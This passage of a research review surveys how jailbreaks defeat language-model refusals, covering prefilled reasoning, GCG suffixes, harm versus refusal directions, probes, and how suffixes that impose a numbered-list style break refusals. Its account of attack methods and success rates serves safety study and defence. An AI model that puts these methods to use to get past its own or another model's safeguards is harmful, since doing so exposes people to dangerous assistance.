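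Reasoning models also tend to follow a bad start. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), Peng, Chen and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model the first 200 words of a much less safe model's reasoning, and the share of its answers that were safe fell from 72% to 35%. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that manipulating the opening of the output led to many more harmful answers whether or not the model reasoned at length, although longer reasoning helped somewhat. But similar text at the end of the user's message did not get past the models' main safeguards.

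A model can give a safe final answer after unsafe reasoning. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that prefilling damaged the safety of the reasoning more than that of the answer. When only the answer stayed safe, the model seems to have refused out of habit, even though its chain of thought no longer supported refusal.

Training can also teach a model to recover from a bad start to its reasoning. Peng and colleagues supplied the opening of the model's reasoning, making it unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones, and rewarded the model only for a good final answer. To earn the reward, the model had to overrule what appeared to be its own reasoning. Under GCG attack, an 8-billion-parameter model answered safely 30% of the time before training, 71% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 88% after this method. After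 this method, the model also answered more harmless requests that sound dangerous than it did after ordinary reinforcement learning, so it had not just learned to refuse more often. Supplying safe openings worked worse than supplying none, presumably because the model could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that after training that rewarded reasoning about safety, the model's divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the output on safety-related requests and low on general ones. Shallow safety training is therefore common with current methods but not inherent to language models.

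Suffix attacks on reasoning models are harder to interpret than attacks on ordinary chat models. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a small model to reason about safety and found it more robust to GCG than comparable models without reasoning. They aimed the search at the first words of the reasoning, because targeting the answer would have meant searching through the whole chain of thought, which required too much compute. An attack can produce those first words and still fail, because the model has hundreds more tokens of reasoning in which it can turn towards a refusal. The improved robustness may be due partly to better judgment and partly to the distance between the words the attack targets and the answer the attacker wants.

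## Whether the model still recognises harm when it complies

A suffix may make a model comply with a harmful request by preventing it from recognising the harm. This failure would resemble a mistake of perception and reveal little about the model's values. But if the model still recognises the harm, its compliance needs another explanation. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to measure recognition of harm separately from refusal.

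### Separating harm from refusal

The refusal direction cannot show whether a model still recognises harm when it complies, because the direction could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations on the last token of the user's instruction and on the last chat-template token. They chose these positions after finding that models refused much less often without the template tokens that follow the instruction.

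At each position, they checked whether a request the model had handled wrongly lay closer to the harmful requests it had correctly refused or to the harmless ones it had correctly answered.

| Mistake | Closest group at the last instruction token | Closest group at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

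The activations therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's coming behaviour at the end of the template. The harm direction *h* is the difference between the averages at the earlier position:

h = average a(last instruction token, harmful) − average a(last instruction token, harmless)

Adding either direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot show that the directions differ. Zhao and colleagues instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". In this test, the word that sounds like a refusal means that the request is safe. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

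| Request in the question | Usual reply | After changing the harm direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the refusal direction made the model reply that making a bomb could not cause harm. If the direction represented danger, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. The direction seems to produce words of refusal even where those words express the wrong judgment. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

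A commenter on the forum version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that replying "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may be shallower than a true refusal, and suggested that fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse by using certain tokens. Their suggestion is close to the view that refusal is a surface mapping, but it does not extend that view to the model's recognition of harm.

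They also found that harm directions varied between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. This may help explain why a single suffix can work on many topics, since it can suppress a common refusal signal without affecting the model's separate representations of, say, fraud and violence.

The harm and refusal signals are still connected, and recognising harm normally helps to cause refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) broke each activation down into many features, few of which are active at once. They classed features that mattered for every category of harm as refusal features and those specific to some categories as harm features. Turning down the harm features reduced refusal-feature activity on the template tokens by 48% in Gemma-2-2B and 51% in Llama-3.1-8B,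 while turning down a random set 100 times larger reduced it by only 5% and 19%.

### What a suffix does to the harm signal

A suffix cannot change the activations on the request's tokens, so a harm signal on the last of those tokens will survive every suffix attack. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, makes the same point about prefilling. In four small models, requests answered under prefilling had scored as high for harm as refused requests, but prefilled text comes after the prompt and cannot affect that score.

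So a high harm score on the request itself does not help us choose between the two readings. Activations on the later tokens are more informative, because a suffix can change them.

Zhao and colleagues tested adversarial suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. These jailbreaks generally lowered the model's refusal signal, and some did so while leaving its harm signal strong. They also built a detector from the harm signal and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a model trained for the task. The detector's advantage was clearest on persuasion. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasive jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

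Yeo and colleagues used readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire, because GCG failed on their two models. These suffixes cut refusal-feature activity by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, once the suffix reached its key framing word, turning down the harm features barely reduced refusal activity any further. The suffix may have stopped the harm features from triggering refusal, but the effect may also have been small because there was less refusal activity left to remove.

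The models in the study did not always recognise harm when they complied. Successful attacks that reworded harmful requests to look innocent reduced harm-feature activity by 49% in Gemma and 10% in Llama. Rewording changes the request itself, so it can hide the harm in a way that a suffix after the request cannot.

The most direct evidence on GCG suffixes comes from Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues' *From Stories to Features* (2026). They had language models write pairs of stories contrasting a concept with its opposite, such as honesty and deception, and used the differences in activations to build directions for 1,036 concept pairs. They then measured how GCG suffixes changed the activation at the last template token before the answer. In three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, the suffixes moved the activation towards concepts such as "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure".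 In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling a request written in cipher.

Those shifts suggest that the model has not mistaken the request for an innocent one. However, each direction runs between two opposites, so a shift towards generating harmful content could just be a shift away from safe behaviour, which we already knew had occurred. Scherbakov and colleagues also warn that a large value on a direction can come from a related concept instead of the one the direction is meant to represent.

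Pushing the activations back made the attacks less effective. The average harmfulness of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.527 to 0.079 on Qwen3-8B and from 0.340 to 0.201 on Llama-3.1-8B. Random pushes of the same size lowered it to 0.377 and 0.332. So on Qwen, part of the improvement came from simply disturbing the attack, but most of it depended on the direction of the push.

Yin, Han and Li found attention heads that remain active during jailbreaks. This is weaker evidence that the model recognises harm, because a head can be active without representing the request as harmful.

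### How other jailbreaks compare

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured harm and refusal signals both before and during the answer. They left out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed a suffix, and tested three readable jailbreaks instead. On Llama-3.1-8B, these had different effects:

| Jailbreak | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
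|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a character | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weaker, but distinct from harmless answers |

The researchers derived harm and refusal directions for the answer from activations averaged over its first 32 tokens. The harm direction contrasts harmful answers with harmless ones, and the refusal direction contrasts refusals with harmful answers. They obtained the harmful answers by removing the ordinary refusal direction.

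In the rewording result, the refusal signal was present before the answer, yet the model complied. This does not fit the paper's general claim that successful attacks suppress refusal before the answer begins. For signals during the answer, the researchers plotted each group at the token where its signal peaked, which shows that the signal appeared at some point but does not show that it lasted.

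How far the harm and refusal directions separate depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and separated in the later layers. Chua and colleagues report that the two directions separate during the answer in all five model families they tested (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma). Before the answer, the separation varied between families. The separation during the answer was less clear in Qwen, where the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69 in one late layer, compared with 0.27 in Llama.

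They then trained models to activate both directions on harmful requests. Leaving out the parts of the objective that deal with the answer and with preserving other abilities, the loss for a harmful request is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

Here p_harm and p_refusal measure how closely the activations align with each direction. The loss is zero when both exceed the target *m*. On harmless requests, training penalises any positive alignment. Training also includes examples of refusals.

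The table compares this method with ordinary training on the same requests and refusals. Attack success is an average over four readable jailbreaks, and the last two columns show how often the model refused harmless requests in two test sets. All figures are percentages.

| Model and further training | Attack success | Needless refusals, XSTest | Needless refusals, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 43.0 | 10.9 | 7.4 |
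| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 15.7 | 23.9 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, none | 63.2 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary | 25.7 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

Ordinary training made the models safer partly by making them refuse more requests of every kind. HARC made them safer without this general increase in refusals, which suggests that they could already distinguish harmful from harmless requests better than their refusals showed.

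HARC's results do not prove that the training only reconnected an intact recognition of harm to refusal. The loss never compares the harm and refusal directions, and it strengthens both signals. HARC also worked least well where there was little harm signal to strengthen. Requests disguised as code still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama, down from 35%. Training on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo the method, and the researchers did not test attacks designed against it.

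### A harm signal partway through the answer

Inserting the tokens that normally open the model's turn into the middle of a harmful answer can make it stop and refuse. Zhang and colleagues also examined the activations on those inserted tokens, in a method they call Any-Depth Alignment. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. It computes

score = w · a + b

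where *a* is the activation and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A positive score means "harmful". The researchers trained their probes on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, taking a sample every 25 tokens through the first 500 tokens of each answer.

Probes on inserted template tokens correctly classified more than 99.5% of new samples as harmful or harmless across several model families. Probes on the last ordinary token of the answer did substantially worse, and the gap grew with the length of the answer. Harmful and harmless cases overlapped immediately after the prompt. As the answer went on, they separated clearly on the inserted tokens but became more mixed on the ordinary ones. Inserting a line break worked much less well than inserting part of the template.

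The probe also flagged nearly all of the harmful answers from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. That model's behaviour gave little sign that it recognised the harm, since it often continued answering after the researchers inserted the tokens.

Zhang and colleagues tested GCG suffixes along with three attacks that use readable text. They ran the probe every 25 tokens and counted an attack as successful only if no check flagged the answer. On Gemma-2-9B, the average success rate across the four attacks fell from more than 50% to 2%. The method flagged only 0.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. A suffix can therefore make the model start a harmful answer without preventing it from representing that answer as harmful later.

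The researchers describe the inserted tokens as unlocking a judgment the model already has. A more modest explanation is that the model may assess the harm only when it processes these tokens, since they attend to the whole conversation. In that case, the model can recognise harm when returned to the position where it learned to refuse, but it did not necessarily recognise harm as it wrote. The weaker results on ordinary answer tokens fit this explanation. The signals that Chua and colleagues found on answer tokens count against it, though those signals came from readable jailbreaks.

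### Whether the probes measure harm

A probe may also detect something that tends to accompany harm rather than harm itself. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were at least 98% accurate on requests like those in training, then tested them on other collections. One probe, on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, detected none of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on requests like those in training.

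The researchers next replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless and kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Depending on the model and data, the probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. When the researchers reworded those versions to remove the original phrasing, the probes correctly classified between 83% and 100% of them. The probes had evidently learned a good deal about how people phrase test questions.

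Other probes have done better. Kwon's probe flagged only 12% of the harmless questions in XSTest, although it gave much lower scores to harmful requests worded differently from its training data. Training it on more varied data raised the false alarm rate to 64%. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes a detector that combines signals from several layers and generalises well to new benchmarks. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports that tracking the harm signal from layer to layer detected adversarial jailbreaks better than every dedicated guard model tested.

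A probe may also perform badly because researchers trained it on too narrow a set of examples, so its failure does not prove that the model fails to recognise harm. The test with "Certainly" and "No" is stronger evidence than any probe's accuracy, because changing the harm direction changed the model's own answer to a question about harm. The objection that the signals only correlate with harm is therefore serious for particular probes, but it does not explain all of the evidence.

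### Knowing and caring

Even a perfect probe would show only that a model has information about harm. A model may need to represent what makes an answer harmful in order to write it competently, just as knowing that burglary is illegal helps a burglar avoid the police.

Fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests without removing its ability to recognise harm. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had minimal effect on its harm signal. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful answers, and their probe still detected about 90% of prefilled harmful answers from Gemma 2 and nearly all of those from Llama 2. A harm probe can therefore give much the same result for a model trained to assist with crimes as for one trained to refuse, so it does not measure what safety training adds.

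Evidence of concern has to come from what the model does with the information that a request is harmful, and experiments suggest that this information affects refusal. Turning down harm features weakened refusal in experiments by Yeo and colleagues. Kwon used a weakened form of prefilling, and the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. When a refused request was compared with an answered one, the refused request had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. Neither the length of the request nor the number of alarming words predicted refusal. Stronger recognition of harm apparently made the model somewhat harder to push into compliance.

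Adding the harm direction back while the model wrote its answer also restored some refusals under full-strength prefilling. In the better of two settings, the model refused 48% of the time, compared with 14% when random directions of the same strength were added. So recognition influences behaviour somewhat, but an attack can overpower it. This makes it more plausible that suffixes weaken the link between recognition and refusal than that they stop the model from noticing the harm, and it favours the surface-mapping reading of refusal.

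A model that complies with a harmful request may still have a value against harm. We usually say that people who know better but give in under pressure have a weak commitment, not that they have none. But a link from recognising harm to refusing is not enough to establish a commitment, since a smoke alarm has a sensor connected to a bell and we don't think it cares about fires.

A model's concern about harm should affect more than whether it refuses. Even with its refusals disabled, a model with this concern might leave out the most dangerous step, warn the user or suggest something safer. Researchers could test this by removing the refusal direction, strengthening the harm direction and checking whether the answers become less useful for causing harm. If the harm direction only ever affects how often the model refuses, it is closer to a trigger for refusal than to a concern about harm.

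## Nonsense strings that steer harmless behaviour

If nonsense strings change harmless behaviour as easily as they overturn refusals, their success against refusals is weaker evidence about refusal in particular. Several groups have tested this on language models, but the debate behind their experiments began with images.

### Patterns that predict but make no sense to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial changes to an image often alter patterns that people can't see but that do predict what the image shows. A classifier is trained only for accuracy, so it learns any pattern that helps, whether a dog's ears or a faint texture.

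They define a feature as a function *f* that gives each image *x* a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its value tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E is the average over images. A feature is also robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst permitted small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose dogs are labelled +1 and cats −1, and a faint texture averages 0.5 on dogs and −0.5 on cats. Its usefulness is 0.5. If an attacker can shift the texture by 0.8 without visibly altering the picture, its worst-case usefulness is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so a classifier that relies on it will make mistakes. The texture is therefore a useful but non-robust feature. If ear shape is equally useful but the attacker can shift it by only 0.1, its worst-case usefulness is 0.4.

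To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph imperceptibly so that a classifier put it in a wrong class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the results looked like mislabelled photographs. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When the wrong classes had been chosen at random, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

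In a second version, the wrong label depended on the true class, so all dogs, for example, had the same wrong label. The visible content of each picture now pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The new classifier was still right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned a good deal from the invisible changes.

This could also explain transfer. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same faint patterns, and a change that exploits those patterns will fool both. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled pictures, those that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original adversarial images.

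### Bugs, shortcuts and artefacts

Some adversarial images fool a classifier without exploiting useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built images that fooled one classifier but not a group of similar ones. Only 0.8% of them fooled a newly trained classifier in the intended way, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. A network trained on them with the wrong labels learned almost nothing about real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial images exploit useful features, and that the result strengthened the link between such features and transfer.

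Other work weakened the evidence from the original experiment. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained networks in several ways on images containing only non-robust features. On one dataset, networks that learned from labels reached 64.5% of normal performance, compared with 14.1% for networks that learned by removing noise from images and 7.4% for those that learned by matching different versions of the same image. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features resemble shortcuts that suit one way of learning. Language models learn mostly by predicting text, without labels, so the findings on image classifiers may not carry over to them.

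Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, suggest that bugs and feature-based examples lie on a spectrum. They applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while about 86% of the ones built not to transfer went back to the correct label. Adversarial examples that don't transfer therefore tend to be more fragile, at least in images.

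In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner adds artefacts as a possibility between noise and real features. An artefact is a pattern that carries information but comes partly from the instrument that detects it. A lens flare in a photograph shows where a light source is, although there was no flare in the scene. Buckner also describes a cycling route through a German forest where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged shape he saw predicted perfectly that he was in that forest, but it was not a feature of the forest.

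One test he proposes is to change the pattern and see whether this has predictable effects on the thing under study. If it does, the pattern is more likely to be real. The jagged shape is an artefact because medication might remove the migraine but would change nothing about the trees. He warns against dismissing a pattern just because people can't perceive it, since some birds see colours in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. He adds that what counts as an artefact can depend on the investigator's purpose.

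In text, a suffix could exploit a real feature, an artefact, or both. It exploits a real feature if its tokens are associated with a certain kind of reply in ordinary writing. It exploits an artefact if its effect comes from how the model processes text, as it would if the tokens only drew attention away from the request.

### From pixels to tokens

The comparison between adversarial suffixes and adversarial images is imperfect, because people can see a suffix but not the changes to an image. But Melamed and McCabe (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found that many ordinary prompts have unreadable counterparts that elicit similar behaviour from a model, and that these counterparts transfer between models.

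*Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) examines such pairs in six models and sorts the tokens of the unreadable prompts by what they do. The last token has a large influence and is hard to replace. Some tokens are loosely related in meaning to the text the model writes, and tokens with similar meanings can replace them. Others are fillers, which the researchers could exchange for many unrelated tokens but could not delete. The model ignores the rest. The same factors affect how models process ordinary sentences, so models don't seem to use a separate mechanism for nonsense prompts. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) makes a similar argument about images, that some patterns that look meaningless are entangled with meaningful ones.

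### Making a model write a chosen sentence

In 2024, Cherepanova and Zou used GCG to search for prompts made entirely of nonsense that would make a model write a particular sentence. They took 200 target sentences from each of four sources and counted a prompt as successful only if the output contained the exact sentence. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

| Model | Wikipedia | News titles | Company emails | Harmful strings |
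|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66 | 40 | 35 | 81 |
| Vicuna-13B | 71 | 44 | 35 | 77 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40 | 29 | 20 | 55 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 30 | 13 | 13 | 42 |

Nonsense strings can also control harmless output. Harmful target strings were the easiest to elicit on every model, which is surprising for models that had undergone some safety training.

The four sources also differ in ways that have nothing to do with harm. Short targets were much easier. For targets of up to 10 tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B, but for targets of more than 22 tokens it succeeded less than 20% and 10% of the time. Predictable text also seemed easier. Cherepanova and Zou measured predictability by the log perplexity, which is the model's average surprise at each of the *n* tokens in a text:

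log perplexity = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ)

The Wikipedia sentences and harmful strings had the lowest average perplexity of the four sources, and the search almost never succeeded when the target was a random string of tokens. Harmful strings may therefore have been easy targets because they were predictable. The evidence is thin because it comes from comparing only four sources, and individual sentences showed no clear trend.

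A second measurement is more revealing. Cherepanova and Zou also asked the models in plain English to repeat each target sentence, and compared how surprising the sentence was after that request and after the nonsense prompt. These are the average log perplexities for Llama-2-7B-Chat, where a lower number means that the model is more likely to write the sentence:

| Prompt | Wikipedia | News titles | Company emails | Harmful strings |
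|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to repeat the sentence | 1.90 | 1.92 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| Nonsense prompt | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.48 |

The harmful strings were the least likely of the four kinds of text after the plain request, but the most likely after nonsense. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model showed the same reversal. The difference between the rows is not very informative, because the search tailored each nonsense prompt to its target sentence. The order within each row matters more. Llama-2's training seems to have made it somewhat less likely to repeat harmful sentences when someone asks in English, but that training had little or no effect when the prompt was nonsense. For Vicuna, which had less safety training, the harmful strings were not the least likely even after the plain request.

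This supports the surface-mapping reading, because the reluctance depended on the form of the prompt. But the nonsense prompts contained no recognisable harmful request, so the model had nothing to refuse until it had started writing. A suffix attack, by contrast, includes the harmful request in plain words.

The study also tested a trained behaviour unrelated to safety, using a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. Nonsense prompts made this version write 36% of 60 factual sentences about the books, compared with 66% for the original model, so the fine-tuning gave partial protection. This suggests that refusal is not the only trained behaviour that nonsense prompts can break. To compare refusal with forgetting fairly, researchers would need to run the search on harmful strings before and after safety training, as this study did for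 forgetting.

Nonsense prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained pieces such as "wiki", and those for news titles sometimes contained "news" or "title". The word "wiki" never appeared in the target sentences, so the search had found a clue to the kind of document rather than just copying words from the answer. In Buckner's terms, this looks like a real feature, since "wiki" goes with encyclopaedic writing in ordinary text.

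Other properties of the prompts look more like bugs. Removing or replacing a single token made more than 70% of the successful prompts fail, and removing the punctuation made 97% of those for Llama-2 fail. In the image experiments, this kind of fragility was associated with exploiting the quirks of one network. However, a prompt counted as successful only if the model reproduced a sentence word for word, so a damaged prompt that failed might still have produced something on the same subject.

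### Reading scrambled instructions

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for strings that look like noise but keep the meaning of an ordinary sentence. For a sentence *S*, they looked for the string *x* from which several models *M* could best reconstruct *S* when given tasks *t*, such as translating *x* back into natural language:

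x* = the string x that maximises Σ_M Σ_t log p_M(S | x, t)

The search started with the words of the sentence in random order, mixed with special characters, and then swapped tokens much as GCG does. In one example, the words left after removing the noise were "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He". In the original, Brandon sold 86 geckos last year and twice as many the year before.

Duan and colleagues then gave models a scrambled passage and asked questions about it in normal English. One set of passages described things that do not exist, so the models could not answer from memory. The other set contained 100 simple arithmetic problems. The table shows the average accuracy of five models not used in the search, including Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o.

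| Passage | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 98 | 88 |
| Shuffled words with special characters | 54 | 27 |
| Scrambled text after the search | 80 | 54 |

The middle row matters because the search started from this kind of text. Models could answer about half of the factual questions from shuffled words alone, so part of their success came from spotting keywords. But the search added 26 or 27 points on both sets, and the improvement transferred to models from different companies. Pretrained models without chat training could also answer some arithmetic questions about scrambled text, which suggests that the ability comes largely from pretraining.

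The researchers also tested whether models could learn from scrambled instructions. They took 1,000 instructions with good answers, scrambled only the instructions, and fine-tuned three base models on the result. Another language model compared their responses with those of the same base models trained on the readable instructions. The models trained on scrambled instructions won 49.78% of the comparisons for Llama-3-8B, 47.13% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.22% for Llama-3-70B, where 50% would mean the two kinds of training worked equally well.

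Near parity is less impressive than it sounds if the models learned mostly from the answers. Duan and colleagues therefore trained other versions with random tokens in place of the instructions, or with no instructions at all. These are the overall scores on MixEval, a collection of question-answering tests:

| Instructions in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7 | 60.5 | 76.0 |
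| Scrambled | 54.7 | 60.5 | 74.8 |
| None | 51.6 | 58.2 | 63.1 |
| Random tokens | 49.9 | 52.6 | 62.7 |

The two smaller models scored only two to four points lower without instructions, so most of their score on this test did not depend on the instructions. Llama-3-70B scored nearly 12 points higher with scrambled instructions than with none, which is good evidence that at least the largest model got usable meaning from the scrambled instructions.

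The scrambled strings still contained many words from the original sentences, and the search worked much less well when the researchers excluded those words. The models seem to pick out the relevant words and infer how they fit together, with help from the question that follows, so the strings are more like badly damaged text than a secret language. The result shows that text that looks like noise to people can still steer a model's behaviour. It doesn't show that GCG suffixes have meanings, because Duan and colleagues searched for strings that preserve a meaning and GCG does not.

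### A numbered list that breaks refusals

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *Unleashing the Unseen* whether a suffix trained only to change the style of harmless answers would also break refusals. Their study provides the most direct link between harmless behaviour and refusal. They are a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who separated harm from refusal.

Researchers took 1,000 harmless prompts and had a language model rewrite the answers, once as poems and once as point-by-point lists. They filtered out anything harmful. Then, for each style, they searched for one suffix that made a model answer in that style. Some suffixes consisted of real tokens, and others were embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. An embedding suffix doesn't have to match real text, so it is more powerful, but only someone with direct access to the model can use it.

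The researchers attached each suffix to 500 harmless prompts to see how often the style appeared, and to 520 harmful requests. The table gives both results as percentages, as judged by GPT-4.

| Suffix | Llama-2-7B: style appears | Llama-2-7B: attack success | Mistral-7B: style appears | Mistral-7B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, tokens | 88.4 | 0.0 | 77.0 | 66.8 |
| List, tokens | 87.0 | 67.8 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
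| Poem, embeddings | 96.4 | 3.8 | 94.4 | 89.0 |
| List, embeddings | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

These suffixes were made without any harmful examples. The list suffix still broke refusals on both models, so a string can be an effective attack even if nobody was searching for harmful output.

The two token suffixes changed Llama-2's style about equally often, but the poem suffix produced no harmful answers, while the list suffix produced them for two-thirds of the requests. Controlling the model's style is therefore not enough to break a refusal. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern with embeddings, giving harmful answers to 5.4% of requests with the poem style and 93.6% with the list style. On Mistral and Vicuna, which are less resistant, both styles usually produced harmful answers.

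Part of the explanation may be how each style begins. The list answers in the training data started with a numbered point, which few refusals do. A suffix that makes "1." the likely first token may therefore get the model past the opening words where safety training has most of its effect, much as prefilling does. A poem can begin in many ways, and a refusal can be written as a poem. Lists are also a natural form for instructions, which many harmful requests ask for. A useful control would be to replace the suffix with a plain English request for a numbered list. If Llama-2 still refused, the suffix must be doing more than setting the format.

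Zhao and colleagues also trained suffixes on harmful requests and answers, then attached them to harmless prompts and looked for changes in style. A token suffix that broke 77.8% of Llama-2's refusals also turned 78.6% of its answers to harmless prompts into bullet points. Two embedding suffixes made answers repetitive or similar to programs in BASIC, an old programming language. The researchers report that some suffixes had no style they could recognise. Those suffixes might have a feature that people can't see, or no feature at all.

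The contrast between lists and poems remained when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same harmless answers and then gave them harmful requests without any suffix. The table shows the attack success rates in per cent. All were zero before fine-tuning.

| Harmless training data | Llama-2 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in mixed styles | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Poems | 14.2 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
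| Lists | 80.4 | 75.2 | 72.7 |

These models' inputs contained no nonsense strings, so such strings cannot explain the large gap between lists and poems. A conflict between answering in a list and refusing would explain it, although fine-tuning changes a model's parameters and could also weaken refusal in other ways.

### An instruction that people cannot read

If a suffix has a meaning for the model, the model may have understood it well enough to follow it. This supports the surface-mapping reading in one respect, because it weakens the defence that strange input confuses the model. In the clearest case, the model followed an instruction about layout, which is no more a reason to help with a crime than the earlier instruction to use alphabetical order.

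The same evidence also weakens the inference that refusal must be a very crude mechanism, which people often draw after describing suffixes as meaningless strings that switch it off. A suffix that works as an instruction triggers another trained tendency, to answer in the form the user wants. If that tendency overrides refusal, it does not follow that refusal is crude. Llama-2 could also keep refusing when given the poem suffix, even though that suffix changed most of its harmless answers.

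The range of these effects supports the input-quirk reading. Nonsense strings can make models write encyclopaedia entries, recall books they were trained to forget and change the style of harmless answers, and none of this has to involve a safety mechanism. But the evidence does not show that refusal is as easy to override as other trained behaviour. Developers have no reason to train a model against lists or poems, so changing the layout of a harmless answer meets little resistance, whereas breaking a refusal means overcoming training designed to prevent exactly that. A fairer comparison would be to train a model to follow a harmless rule, such as never naming a colour, as firmly as it learns to refuse, and then measure how much searching it takes to break each behaviour.

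Most of the direct evidence also comes from models that are now old and small. Cherepanova and Zou used only Llama-2 and Vicuna models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues tested their token suffixes on 7-billion-parameter models. Duan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which answered 88% of their factual questions about scrambled text, so larger models can still interpret noisy text. However, GCG suffixes have had little effect on the refusals of several recent commercial models. Repeating the tests of harmless behaviour on those models would show whether they have become less sensitive to nonsense in general or whether only their refusals have become harder to override.

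## Mathematical arguments that such strings must exist

Several researchers have tried to prove something close to the claim that every language model of this kind has working adversarial suffixes, whatever its values. If that claim were true, the existence of a working suffix for a particular model would be no evidence about its values. The arguments mostly address whether a working suffix exists, not whether a search can find it or whether it transfers to other models.

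### Counting strings

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, different strings of 20 tokens. If a random string had only a one in 10⁶⁰ chance of making a model answer some harmful request, about 10⁹⁰ × 10⁻⁶⁰ = 10³⁰ strings would still work. Training would have to push the success rate below one in 10⁹⁰ to leave no working strings, and it would have to do so across strings that almost never resemble anything in the training data.

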